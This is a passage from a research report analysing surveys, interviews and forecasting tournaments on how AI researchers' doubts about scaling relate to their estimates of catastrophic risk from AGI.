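If this explanation is right, future progress depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are harder to check. Models could improve greatly at mathematics without getting better at judging what to study. But much valuable work is checkable, and AI that speeds up checkable research may help people solve the remaining problems sooner.

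Some prominent doubters have not changed their minds. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that LeCun still considered LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, and the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed claims that Astra is AGI. Both positions are compatible with the new scores, since they concern whether systems have reached general intelligence or ever will. The scores do weaken doubts based on specific failures that models have since overcome. In 2025, for instance, Brodsky quoted a complaint that AI still failed at arithmetic any schoolchild could do.

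### Whether these gains count as scaling

Progress since 2025 has relied on reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools such as code execution, as well as on larger networks and more text. Whether scaling has succeeded therefore depends on which of these count as scaling.

People who expect scaling to reach AGI usually define scaling broadly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes their view as allowing for tools, step-by-step reasoning and small improvements in design. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) treats the extra computing that a model uses while answering as a kind of scaling, and suggests letting agents take more steps as another. By this definition, a company that uses ten times as much computing power on reasoning is scaling, as is one that trains a network ten times larger.

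A doubter could answer that the decisive change was rewarding models for correct reasoning, and that no amount of extra training text would have had the same effect. OpenAI's two settings are an even clearer case, since they tripled a score without a larger model. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) considers, for each human ability, how likely AI is to match it by scaling current techniques, by combining them with other known techniques, or by using new ones. Most of the gains since 2025 seem to belong in the second category.

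The 76% of AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling would reach AGI were asked about "current AI approaches". In March 2025, those approaches already included reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools. AAAI's report discussed "large reasoning models" and cited DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, and The Decoder noted that the panel saw fundamental shortcomings despite recent advances in reasoning. Respondents who took the question literally therefore cannot now claim these methods as the missing new idea. Their prediction could still be right, because nobody has shown that these methods will reach AGI.

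Companies may also have found new ideas since then and kept them secret. From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but was very unsure of that share.

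An acceleration without faster growth in computing power is hard to call scaling in the narrow sense. But outsiders cannot tell whether AI contributed new methods or only faster engineering, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR saw no major barrier to further progress over the next twelve months but said it had little confidence in that conclusion. It also noted that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

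Catastrophe estimates depend more on how quickly the remaining obstacles are overcome than on how scaling is defined. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a forum discussion, covers Hassabis's list of longstanding research problems that AI still has to solve. He expects solutions soon, but a commenter sees nothing that could justify such confidence. The commenter suggests asking forecasters about each problem separately, and guesses that many would then give later dates for AGI.

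## Surveys that asked the same researchers about current methods and about risk

AAAI's poll covered only one of the two beliefs, but in three other studies the participants answered questions about both the prospects of AI and its dangers. Field surveyed AI experts. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 about whether AGI would ever exist and whether it would be dangerous.

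In all three studies, researchers who expect AGI tended to take its dangers more seriously. Doubt about current methods predicts concern less well. In the NLP survey, the larger of the two surveys, the correlation between such doubt and concern about catastrophe cannot be much stronger than 0.28 in either direction. The published results of all three studies contain ratings and spoken opinions but no probabilities of catastrophe, so we can't tell from them which researchers' estimates are close to zero.

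### Two worldviews in Field's survey

Field emailed the questionnaire to about 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and a group of safety researchers from Cambridge ERA:AI, the fellowship that funded the survey. Of the respondents, 73 were academics, 18 worked in industry and 10 were safety researchers.

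Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To write them, Field used the LLM Claude to extract common objections from 42 transcripts of Gates's interviews. One statement was "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI". In the survey, AGI meant AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research, so a respondent could disagree with this statement and still expect current methods to produce AI that does most office jobs.

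The table shows the share of respondents who agreed with seven of the statements, and the average rating in each occupation.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
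| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of answers. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect future AIs to have drives for self-preservation and control, and to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

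The statement about existing paradigms belongs to neither cluster. The statements that define the clusters are mostly about what advanced AI would be like if someone built it, so they are closer to conditional estimates than to views about scaling.

Field also reports a link between the clusters and "timelines", meaning when respondents thought people should build AGI. The options ran from "as fast as possible" to "never". Respondents who held the tool view wanted AGI sooner, which makes sense if they consider the technology safe. Their answers don't show when they expect it to arrive.

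### From doubt to distance to lack of concern

Field's paper doesn't report the correlation between "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" and "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", which would be the most useful number here. It gives a full set of correlations for only two of the nine statements. One of these is "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and its correlations with both statements above allow an indirect comparison.

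Respondents who thought existing paradigms could produce AGI were less likely to call AGI too far away to worry about (r = −0.31). Respondents who called it too far away were more likely to call the risks overstated (r = +0.33). Both correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. They fit the idea that doubt about current methods leads people to expect AGI later, which makes them less concerned.

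If this route were the only link between doubt and lack of concern, the correlation between them would be the product of the two correlations, or only about 0.10. (The survey data would show it as −0.10, because the statement about paradigms expresses confidence.) Other routes could make the real figure larger, or cancel it. The two published correlations are mathematically compatible with a direct correlation anywhere between almost −1 and about +0.8, so they don't show whether doubt and lack of concern are linked.

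The second correlation may also exaggerate the effect of expecting AGI to be far off. The statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a claim about time with a claim about worry, so someone who expects AGI in 2070 and thinks the world should start preparing now would disagree with it, as would someone who expects AGI next year. It may correlate with "risks are overstated" partly because both statements play down the danger.

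### Occupation

In the table, the safety researchers had the most confidence in existing paradigms and were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated. But only ten took part, and just seven of them seem to have rated the statements, since every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths (3.57 is 25/7 and 1.57 is 11/7). If one of the seven had answered 1 instead of 5 to a statement, the group's average would have fallen by more than half a point.

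By the same reasoning, about 14 people from industry and 55 academics rated the statements. Even if people's opinions of current methods were unrelated, within each occupation, to whether they thought the risks overstated, differences between the three groups would produce an estimated correlation of about −0.13, because the seven safety researchers have more confidence in current methods and also worry more. Without them the correlation would be practically zero, since academics and industry researchers gave similar average answers to both statements.

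So a survey like Field's could show a link of about the expected size even if doubt had no effect on anyone's concern, because some of the respondents were safety researchers.

Occupation explains less of the link between doubting current methods and thinking AGI is far away. The same calculation for "existing paradigms" and "too far away" gives about −0.08, compared with the −0.31 that Field measured, so most of that correlation must exist within occupations. Academics who doubt current methods probably tend to think AGI is further off than their colleagues do. The published figures don't show how much less they worry as a result.

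### Familiarity with safety research

Another possible confounder is how well researchers know the arguments for concern. Field asked respondents how familiar they were with several concepts from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the argument about self-protection and resources described earlier. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

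People who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (r = −0.23). For scalable oversight, the correlation was −0.21. Both correlations are weak, since even the larger one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. They may again reflect occupation, because safety researchers know these concepts through their work.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But familiarity with the concepts was barely correlated (below 0.1 in every case) with agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Familiarity seems more closely linked to rejecting one way of dismissing the danger.

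Familiarity could explain a link between doubt and concern only if it were related to both, and the evidence that it is related to doubt is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly with calling AGI too far away to worry about (−0.14), which could easily be chance. Knowing about Markov random fields, a specialised statistical model, correlated more strongly (+0.28). Respondents with more specialised technical training may be more inclined to see AGI as distant, or this may be another effect of occupation, since the safety researchers in the sample knew less about such models.

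Field also ran a small experiment on whether familiarity with the arguments changes minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three texts warned about AI or other technologies, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals. The fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people remained by then, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result is weak evidence that brief exposure to the arguments matters little, and the experiment did not test the effect of years of exposure.

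### Ratings and reasons

Field's paper mentions p(doom) in its title, but its results are ratings of agreement, which don't show what probability a respondent gives to catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" because they have in mind public figures who put it at 99%, while someone who puts it at 1% might disagree because they think most people ignore the problem.

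Since 43% of respondents called the risks overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. These respondents can hardly have meant that the risks were negligible.

In written comments, some respondents gave doubt about current methods as a reason not to worry. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another thought that LLMs lacked motives and objectives of their own. The second comment is about the danger of AI rather than how soon general AI will arrive, since a system without objectives would presumably not try to take control, however capable it became.

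Other comments point the opposite way. One respondent thought that neural techniques could never produce AGI, but added that people can certainly deploy AI tools where they don't belong, for example by letting a neural model control a vehicle directly. For this person, the weakness of current methods is a source of risk, though presumably not of extinction. Another respondent said the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about LLMs. Field printed only a selection of the comments, so they don't show how many researchers make these arguments.

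### Language researchers in 2022

Michael and colleagues ran their survey in May and June 2022, half a year before the release of ChatGPT. They analysed answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers at major NLP venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. Americans were overrepresented, at 58% of respondents, and 73% worked in academia. The results are dated, but the sample is about four times as large as the group that rated Field's statements and includes no large group of safety researchers.

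One statement in the survey was that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP. Only 17% of respondents agreed. Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many would agree, and the average guess was 47%, the largest error in the survey.

The statement is not about AGI. Anyone who could think of one important problem that scaling would not solve, such as translation for a language with few written texts, had a reason to disagree with it. Someone might therefore have disagreed while thinking that LLMs would get most of the way to general intelligence.

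Four other statements covered AGI and major risks. 58% of respondents agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards it. 73% found it plausible that automation would change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution had, and 36% found it plausible that decisions made by AI would cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

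These percentages alone show that researchers can doubt scaling without dismissing the danger. If 36% found such a catastrophe plausible and only 17% believed that scaling would be enough, then at least 19% found catastrophe plausible but did not believe in scaling. That is more than half of the people worried about catastrophe. The figure is approximate because each percentage leaves out a few people who declined to take a side.

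### How the language researchers' answers moved together

Michael and colleagues measured the links between answers with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho). It shows how closely the order of respondents, ranked by how strongly they agree with one statement, matches their order for another. Respondents who give the same answer share a rank. Like r, ρ runs from −1 to +1.

The method suits opinion surveys because it uses only the order of the answers, so the step from "disagree" to "weakly disagree" need not be as large as the step from "weakly agree" to "agree". Michael and colleagues put people who gave no opinion in the middle of the scale, and found nearly the same results without those people. With this many respondents, any ρ above about 0.11 is unlikely to be due to chance.

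Agreement with each of the four statements on AGI and major risks correlated positively with agreement with the others. For example, people who thought recent progress led towards AGI were more likely to find a catastrophe plausible. This fits the idea that AI must become powerful before it becomes very dangerous.

The researchers also found "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions (LM stands for language model). The optimists thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some real sense. They were more likely to believe that progress was leading to AGI (ρ = 0.42) and that scaling could solve practically any NLP problem (ρ = 0.30). The pessimists tended to think that the field paid too much attention to scale and needed ideas from linguistics. Michael and colleagues stress that these correlations are moderate and that few people fit either position neatly.

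The published table puts an upper limit on the correlation between pessimism about current methods and worry about catastrophe. It lists the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the survey, the weakest of which is 0.28, and none of them involves the catastrophe statement. That statement's correlations with the statements on scaling, on whether text-only models understand language, and on whether the field focuses too much on scale must therefore each be about 0.28 at most, whether positive or negative.

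Michael and colleagues then used principal component analysis, a method for finding groups of answers that vary together. They turned each person's answers and background into 101 numbers. The first component is the weighted sum of these numbers that varied most from person to person, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The researchers chose a name for each component by looking at the statements with the largest weights.

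The first component, called "Scaling Maximalism", accounts for 11.7% of the variation. It consists mainly of the beliefs that models understand language and that the field's focus on scale is not excessive. The catastrophe statement is not among the five statements with the largest weights there. It appears instead in the third component, "Deep Learning Pessimism", which accounts for 5.2% of the variation.

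"Catastrophic risk is plausible" has a weight of +0.25, the same sign as the weights for the beliefs that research on explaining models is on the wrong track and that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value. This indicates that pessimists about deep learning were more likely than others to think that AI could cause a catastrophe.

The component mostly captures a low opinion of the field's research and its effect on the world, so this result doesn't mean that doubting scaling makes people worry more. None of the component's five main statements concerns scaling, and the researchers chose the name "Deep Learning Pessimism" themselves. The catastrophe statement makes up only about 6% of the component, a share calculated by squaring its weight.

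Researchers with a low opinion of the field might plausibly also fear catastrophe. If nobody can explain why a model gives the answers it does, its errors are harder to catch before they do damage. The survey asked about catastrophic decisions by "AI or machine learning systems", not about AGI, so the danger could come from putting unreliable software in charge of weapons or power grids. In the formula given earlier in this report, that danger falls under risk from AI short of AGI, and doubt about current methods can raise the estimate of that risk.

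Among respondents who expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world in future, 32% found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not expect this. The catastrophe answers may partly reflect people's opinion of their field and have little to do with their views on AGI.

Gender also affects the pattern. Women were more likely than men to think that some important problems would require representations of linguistic structure (65% against 42%), and less likely to think that a text-only model could understand language (37% against 58%). Both answers suggest doubt about LLMs, yet 46% of women found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of all respondents. The differences between men and women therefore tend to make the correlation between doubt and worry more positive, while the safety researchers in Field's sample tend to make it more negative.

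The survey would understate LLM pessimists' worry if many of them rejected the catastrophe statement because of its wording. Several respondents told Michael and colleagues that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong a comparison. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, since people choose the data and put the systems to use. A researcher with that view might reject the statement even if they thought AI was dangerous.

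### Interviews about AGI and its dangers

Interviews can show reasoning that ratings don't capture. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes interviewing each of the 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes in February and March 2022. Nearly all had submitted papers the year before to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences.

Gates recruited them through emails that offered payment and did not mention AI safety, which should have reduced the number who took part because they already cared about it. Few people replied, though, and Gates described those who did as on the "friendly" side. Friendly interviewees may also have been more willing to accept an interviewer's argument.

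The question about AGI separated views on methods from views on outcomes unusually well. The interviewer described AI progress since 2012 and said it might continue with more investment, or might hit a limit and need a change of approach. The interviewer then asked whether AI able to replace all current human jobs would ever exist, by any method, and if so when, so a researcher who doubted scaling could easily say yes.

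Of the 97 researchers, 73 said at some point in the conversation that such AI would exist. Those who thought it never would most often said they couldn't see it coming from current progress. For those who gave this reason, doubt about current methods had become doubt that AGI would ever exist, and only that kind of doubt can produce a very low catastrophe estimate without any view about how dangerous AGI would be.

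Nearly a third of the interviewees had a reason to put the risk from AGI this century near zero, because they thought AGI would never happen (21 people) or was more than 200 years away (9 people). These counts use the earliest date each person accepted and leave out those who gave a very wide range. The interviews took place in early 2022, and many interviewees may have changed their minds since.

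The interviewer also presented an argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five researchers accepted it at some point, and 40 gave only other answers. A second argument was a version of instrumental convergence.

Researchers who accepted either argument were very likely to think AGI would happen. Those who thought AGI would happen were also more likely to accept the arguments, but the tendency was weaker. This is partly because 73 people expected AGI and only 55 accepted the first argument, so at least 18 of those who expected AGI must have rejected it.

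Those who rejected the argument rarely did so because they doubted current methods. They said that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, that people would test systems before releasing them, or that humans also fail to do what others want. These are reasons to give a low conditional estimate, and even a researcher who thinks LLMs will reach AGI in ten years could use any of them.

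The interviews also suggest that familiarity matters less than Field proposes. About 40 of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals that people intend. Roughly 60% of them accepted the argument about designers' intentions. Slightly over half of the others also accepted it, many of them evidently the first time they heard it.

Hearing the case in detail may affect beliefs more than reading a page of it. In a follow-up five or six months after the interviews, 51% of those who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. However, they were judging their own reactions, and there was no comparison group. One person also classified most of the answers by theme while knowing what the interviewees had said elsewhere, which could have made each person's views look more consistent than they were.

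### The size and direction of the link

There is little more recent evidence on both questions from the same researchers. The 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues comes closest. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, members of the survey team present it as a sign that most researchers are not worried about extinction. As described earlier, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or control of AI as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of the others. This is a fivefold difference, but the correlation is only about 0.12 because hardly anyone in either group gave that answer.

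All these studies find that people who expect AGI tend to take its dangers more seriously. The link is modest in the studies that measured its strength, so many people could still expect AGI without being worried.

The evidence on doubt about scaling is weaker and inconsistent. Field's figures suggest that doubters are slightly less concerned, partly because they think AGI is far away and partly because the sample includes safety researchers who believe in current methods. In the NLP survey, the correlation between doubt and concern is too small to appear among the strongest, and researchers with low opinions of NLP research tend to fear catastrophe more. A small negative link between doubt and concern seems most likely in a mixed sample of researchers, though there may be no link.

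If doubt about scaling and lack of concern had a correlation of 0.2, knowing that a researcher doubts scaling would only slightly improve a guess about how worried they are. About 56% of the more doubtful half of researchers would be among the less worried half, compared with 44% of the less doubtful half.

The true link could be stronger than these surveys suggest, because a single rating on a five-point scale measures a person's view only roughly, which makes correlations look smaller. If random error accounted for 40% of the variation in each rating, a true correlation of 0.33 would show up as 0.2. Only about 83 people rated Field's statements, so any correlation there could also be off by 0.2 in either direction by chance. A survey would need about 350 people to detect a true correlation of 0.15 reliably.

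Even if the link were stronger, a large group of researchers would doubt current methods and still worry about catastrophe. In Field's survey, 57% did not agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, and only 27% agreed that existing paradigms can produce AGI. At least 30% of respondents must therefore have agreed with neither statement.

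## Comparisons that separate when AGI arrives from how dangerous it is

Doubt about current methods is weakly linked to lack of concern. This could be because doubters expect AGI later, or because they think it would be less dangerous whenever it came. Researchers can try to separate the two explanations by adjusting correlations for arrival dates, by comparing groups who think AGI equally likely, or by asking people how large the risk would be if AGI arrived in a given period. Most people consider an AGI that arrives decades later a few times less risky. The gaps between worried and unworried forecasters are often much larger than this difference, and they mostly remain when both sides assume that AGI will exist.

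### Removing arrival dates from a correlation

Partial correlation measures how closely two answers move together once a third has been held constant. Let x be a person's doubt about scaling, y their catastrophe estimate and z the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance of existing. Then

r(xy.z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²)]

The product r(xz) × r(yz) is the correlation that doubt and risk would have if arrival dates were the only connection between them. Subtracting it leaves the part of their correlation that dates don't explain. The denominator rescales the result, because holding dates constant also removes some of the variation in doubt and risk.

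In an invented survey, doubt correlates at −0.30 with risk estimates and at +0.60 with later AGI dates, and later dates correlate at −0.25 with risk estimates. The product of the last two correlations is −0.15, so the numerator of the partial correlation is −0.30 + 0.15 = −0.15. The denominator is √(0.64 × 0.9375), or about 0.77, so the partial correlation is about −0.19. Among people who expect AGI in the same year, those with more doubt would still tend to give lower risk estimates.

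The partial correlation of −0.19 holds dates constant, so it leaves out any effect that doubt has through dates. Someone who doubts scaling may expect AGI later and lower their estimate of catastrophe as a result. A partial correlation of zero would therefore mean that doubt affects estimates only by changing when people expect AGI, or that some third factor produces the original correlation through dates. It wouldn't mean that doubt is irrelevant.

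The drop from −0.30 to −0.19 also doesn't show how much of the link between doubt and risk estimates runs through dates. A regression can estimate that share, assuming no unmeasured factor distorts the result. In the invented survey, about −0.07 of the −0.30 would run through dates, and the remaining −0.23 would be direct. The share through dates is small because dates and risk estimates are correlated partly through doubt, which goes with both later dates and lower estimates.

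Real surveys would add complications. The dates people give depend on how the question is asked, as Grace and colleagues found. If random error made up 30% of the variation in dates, an observed partial correlation of −0.19 would correspond to a true one of about −0.13, because controlling for poorly measured dates removes too little of their influence. People who think AGI will never exist have no date, and dropping them would exclude the strongest doubters, so researchers can rank the answers and place "never" last. If safety researchers expect AGI early and, for unrelated reasons, give high estimates of catastrophe, dates will seem to matter more than they do.

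The calculation also needs all three correlations from the same people, and Field published only two that resemble them.

### Dates and risk among people who work on existential risk

The correlation between when people expect AGI and their estimates of existential risk is available for one recent group. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

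The median risk estimate was 25%, and the median expected date for AGI was 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, with a correlation of −0.25 between date and risk. Dates therefore account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.48 to +0.01, so the true correlation in such a group could be fairly strong or absent.

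If this figure held more widely, later arrival dates could produce only a weak link between doubt and low estimates. Even if doubt correlated at 0.60 with later dates, its correlation with risk through those dates alone would be only −0.15.

However, the correlation of −0.25 probably understates the link in a more varied group. No attendee gave a date later than 2045, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036. Dates that vary so little can explain only a small part of the differences in risk estimates. If a wider population had dates three times as spread out, but risk estimates fell by the same amount for each later year and scattered just as widely around that trend, the correlation would be −0.61.

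That correction is probably too large. The published figures imply that people's risk estimates fell by very roughly 1.6 percentage points for each year later they expected AGI. At that rate, someone who expected AGI in about 2055 would put the risk at zero. Few people's estimates can follow that pattern, since an AGI built in 2060 could still cause a catastrophe by 2100. The decline must level off, so the true correlation in a broad population is likely to be stronger than −0.25 but weaker than −0.61.

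The organisers had also, in effect, selected people who were already worried. The lowest risk estimate was 5%, and people who think AGI is a century away rarely become leaders in preventing an AI catastrophe. The survey therefore shows how worried people differ from one another, but gives almost no evidence about why some researchers' estimates are near zero.

The question on risk was also noisy, because it covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause. One attendee attributed most of the risk to indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment considerably more likely, and doubted that disempowerment would necessarily be bad. The definition of AGI also affected the dates, since several attendees said they would have given earlier dates if not for robots, which many manual jobs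 would require.

Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 also leaned towards devoting more resources to the risk of AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards devoting fewer. The organisers did not ask whether current methods would be enough to reach AGI, so it is unclear whether the later dates came from doubt about scaling or from something else, such as slow progress in robotics.

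### Forecasters who assumed AGI by 2070

In a survey after its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, asked forecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. During the tournament, from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Hadshar's account, written with FRI, gives the median estimates from those who also completed the survey.

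| Chance that AI causes human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' estimate divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The superforecasters' estimate of the risk more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, so uncertainty about its arrival had been keeping the estimate down. But the experts' estimate also rose under that assumption, and was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen once AGI existed.

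Some of that disagreement is also about time. Extending the period to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' estimate and barely changed the experts'. Many superforecasters apparently thought that AGI could cause extinction, but that this might take more than thirty years. A forecaster's estimate can therefore be lower because they expect AGI to arrive late or because they expect a long gap between its arrival and a catastrophe. A question that fixes only the arrival date removes the first effect but not the second.

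The two groups did not differ much on whether AGI would arrive by 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI existed, and AI experts gave 87%. On these figures, arrival explains a factor of about 1.2 in the gap between the groups' risk estimates. However, only five AI experts answered that question, and the experts' estimates are not fully consistent with each other. If all their extinction risk came from AGI by 2070, their estimates of 2% overall and 6% given AGI would imply a 33% chance of AGI by then, yet they gave 46% by 2050. Medians from different questions, definitions and groups of people need not multiply consistently, so the ratios are only approximate.

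In their written arguments, teams gave reasons for thinking sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time. Hadshar lists among the main reasons the possibility that scaling laws will fail, so that AI needs new breakthroughs. Scaling laws are the regular relationships between a model's size, data and computing power and its performance. The teams used doubt about scaling as an argument about when such AI would arrive. They gave different arguments about whether it would have a reason or the means to kill everyone, for example that many people live in remote places and that AI might look for resources in space.

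### Sceptics who expected powerful AI

FRI followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which involved 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

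The participants read, made forecasts, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse in population or economic output lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause one this century rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The highest final estimate among the sceptics, 2%, was still below the lowest in the concerned group, 2.4%.

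Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had responded to the risk more seriously than these participants had expected. Two months of argument therefore changed little. The sceptics had read the case for concern at length and could summarise it well, so unfamiliarity with it is not a good explanation for their scepticism.

The sceptics' low estimates of catastrophe did not come from doubting that AI would become powerful. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic gave 90% and the median concerned participant 88%.

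The sceptics put the chance of powerful AI this century at 90%, close to the concerned group's 88%. Dividing each group's overall risk estimate by its chance of powerful AI gives the risk it implies if powerful AI arrives, which is about 23% for the concerned group (20% / 88%) and about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12% / 90%). If the sceptics had shared the 23% estimate and differed only about arrival, they would have had to put the chance of powerful AI at about 0.5% to reach their overall estimate of 0.12%. Their actual figure of 90% is about 170 times higher.

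This calculation treats each group's medians as one person's answers and assigns all the risk to powerful AI, but neither simplification could plausibly close a 170-fold gap. Doubts about whether people would use the technology also explain little of it. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% in the other group. That still leaves the sceptics with a roughly 70% chance that powerful AI would be in wide use.

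#### A later date for AI dominance

The groups did disagree about when AI would reach a more demanding milestone, displacing humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median forecast was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

The share of the gap that this delay explains depends on how the sceptics spread their probability over the centuries. As a rough illustration, if the chance of such a change were the same every year, a median of 2450 would mean a chance of about 12% by 2100, and a median of 2045 about 91%. The later date would then account for a factor of roughly 8 in the estimates, leaving a factor of about 20 to be explained by different views of how dangerous the change would be. If the sceptics thought the change much less likely in this century than in later ones, the delay would explain more.

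The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting centuries between powerful AI and dominant AI. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks that still needed people, as with self-driving cars. They also expected physical skill to lag behind cognitive skill and companies to adopt the technology slowly. One sceptic said that his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later, because he expected AGI to take longer to arrive than people think, then more time to go wrong, and then another long time to kill everyone.

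Doubt about scaling was part of the disagreement. Some sceptics argued that AI capable of causing extinction would need fundamental breakthroughs. One, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Gus, was not convinced that scaling up existing models would produce what he called sentience, and concluded that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was not inevitable by 2100. But Ume, a concerned participant, also denied that more computing power alone would be enough for superintelligence. Ume thought a clever combination of existing ingredients would be enough if computing power kept growing. Two participants could therefore both doubt that scaling alone was enough and still end up in opposite groups, because they disagreed about how much else was needed.

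The sceptics as a group accepted that existing technology made powerful AI highly likely this century, but they doubted the step from there to AI that surpasses people in every relevant respect. A poll question about whether current methods will reach AGI would miss this doubt if respondents took AGI to mean only powerful AI.

#### Severity and time

The gap between the groups' forecasts depends heavily on what counts as a disaster and the period the forecast covers. These are the groups' median forecasts for outcomes AI might cause.

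| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Concerned estimate divided by sceptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of several severe harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the same harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The harms in the last two rows include extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. Within this century, the ratio between the groups' estimates falls from 167 to 4.6 as the outcome becomes less extreme. Extending the period to a thousand years then lowers it to 1.3. Participants gave the similar totals of 30% and 40% in a single survey on long-term outcomes, so the similarity does not mean that discussion brought the groups together. The groups agree much less about any particular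 century.

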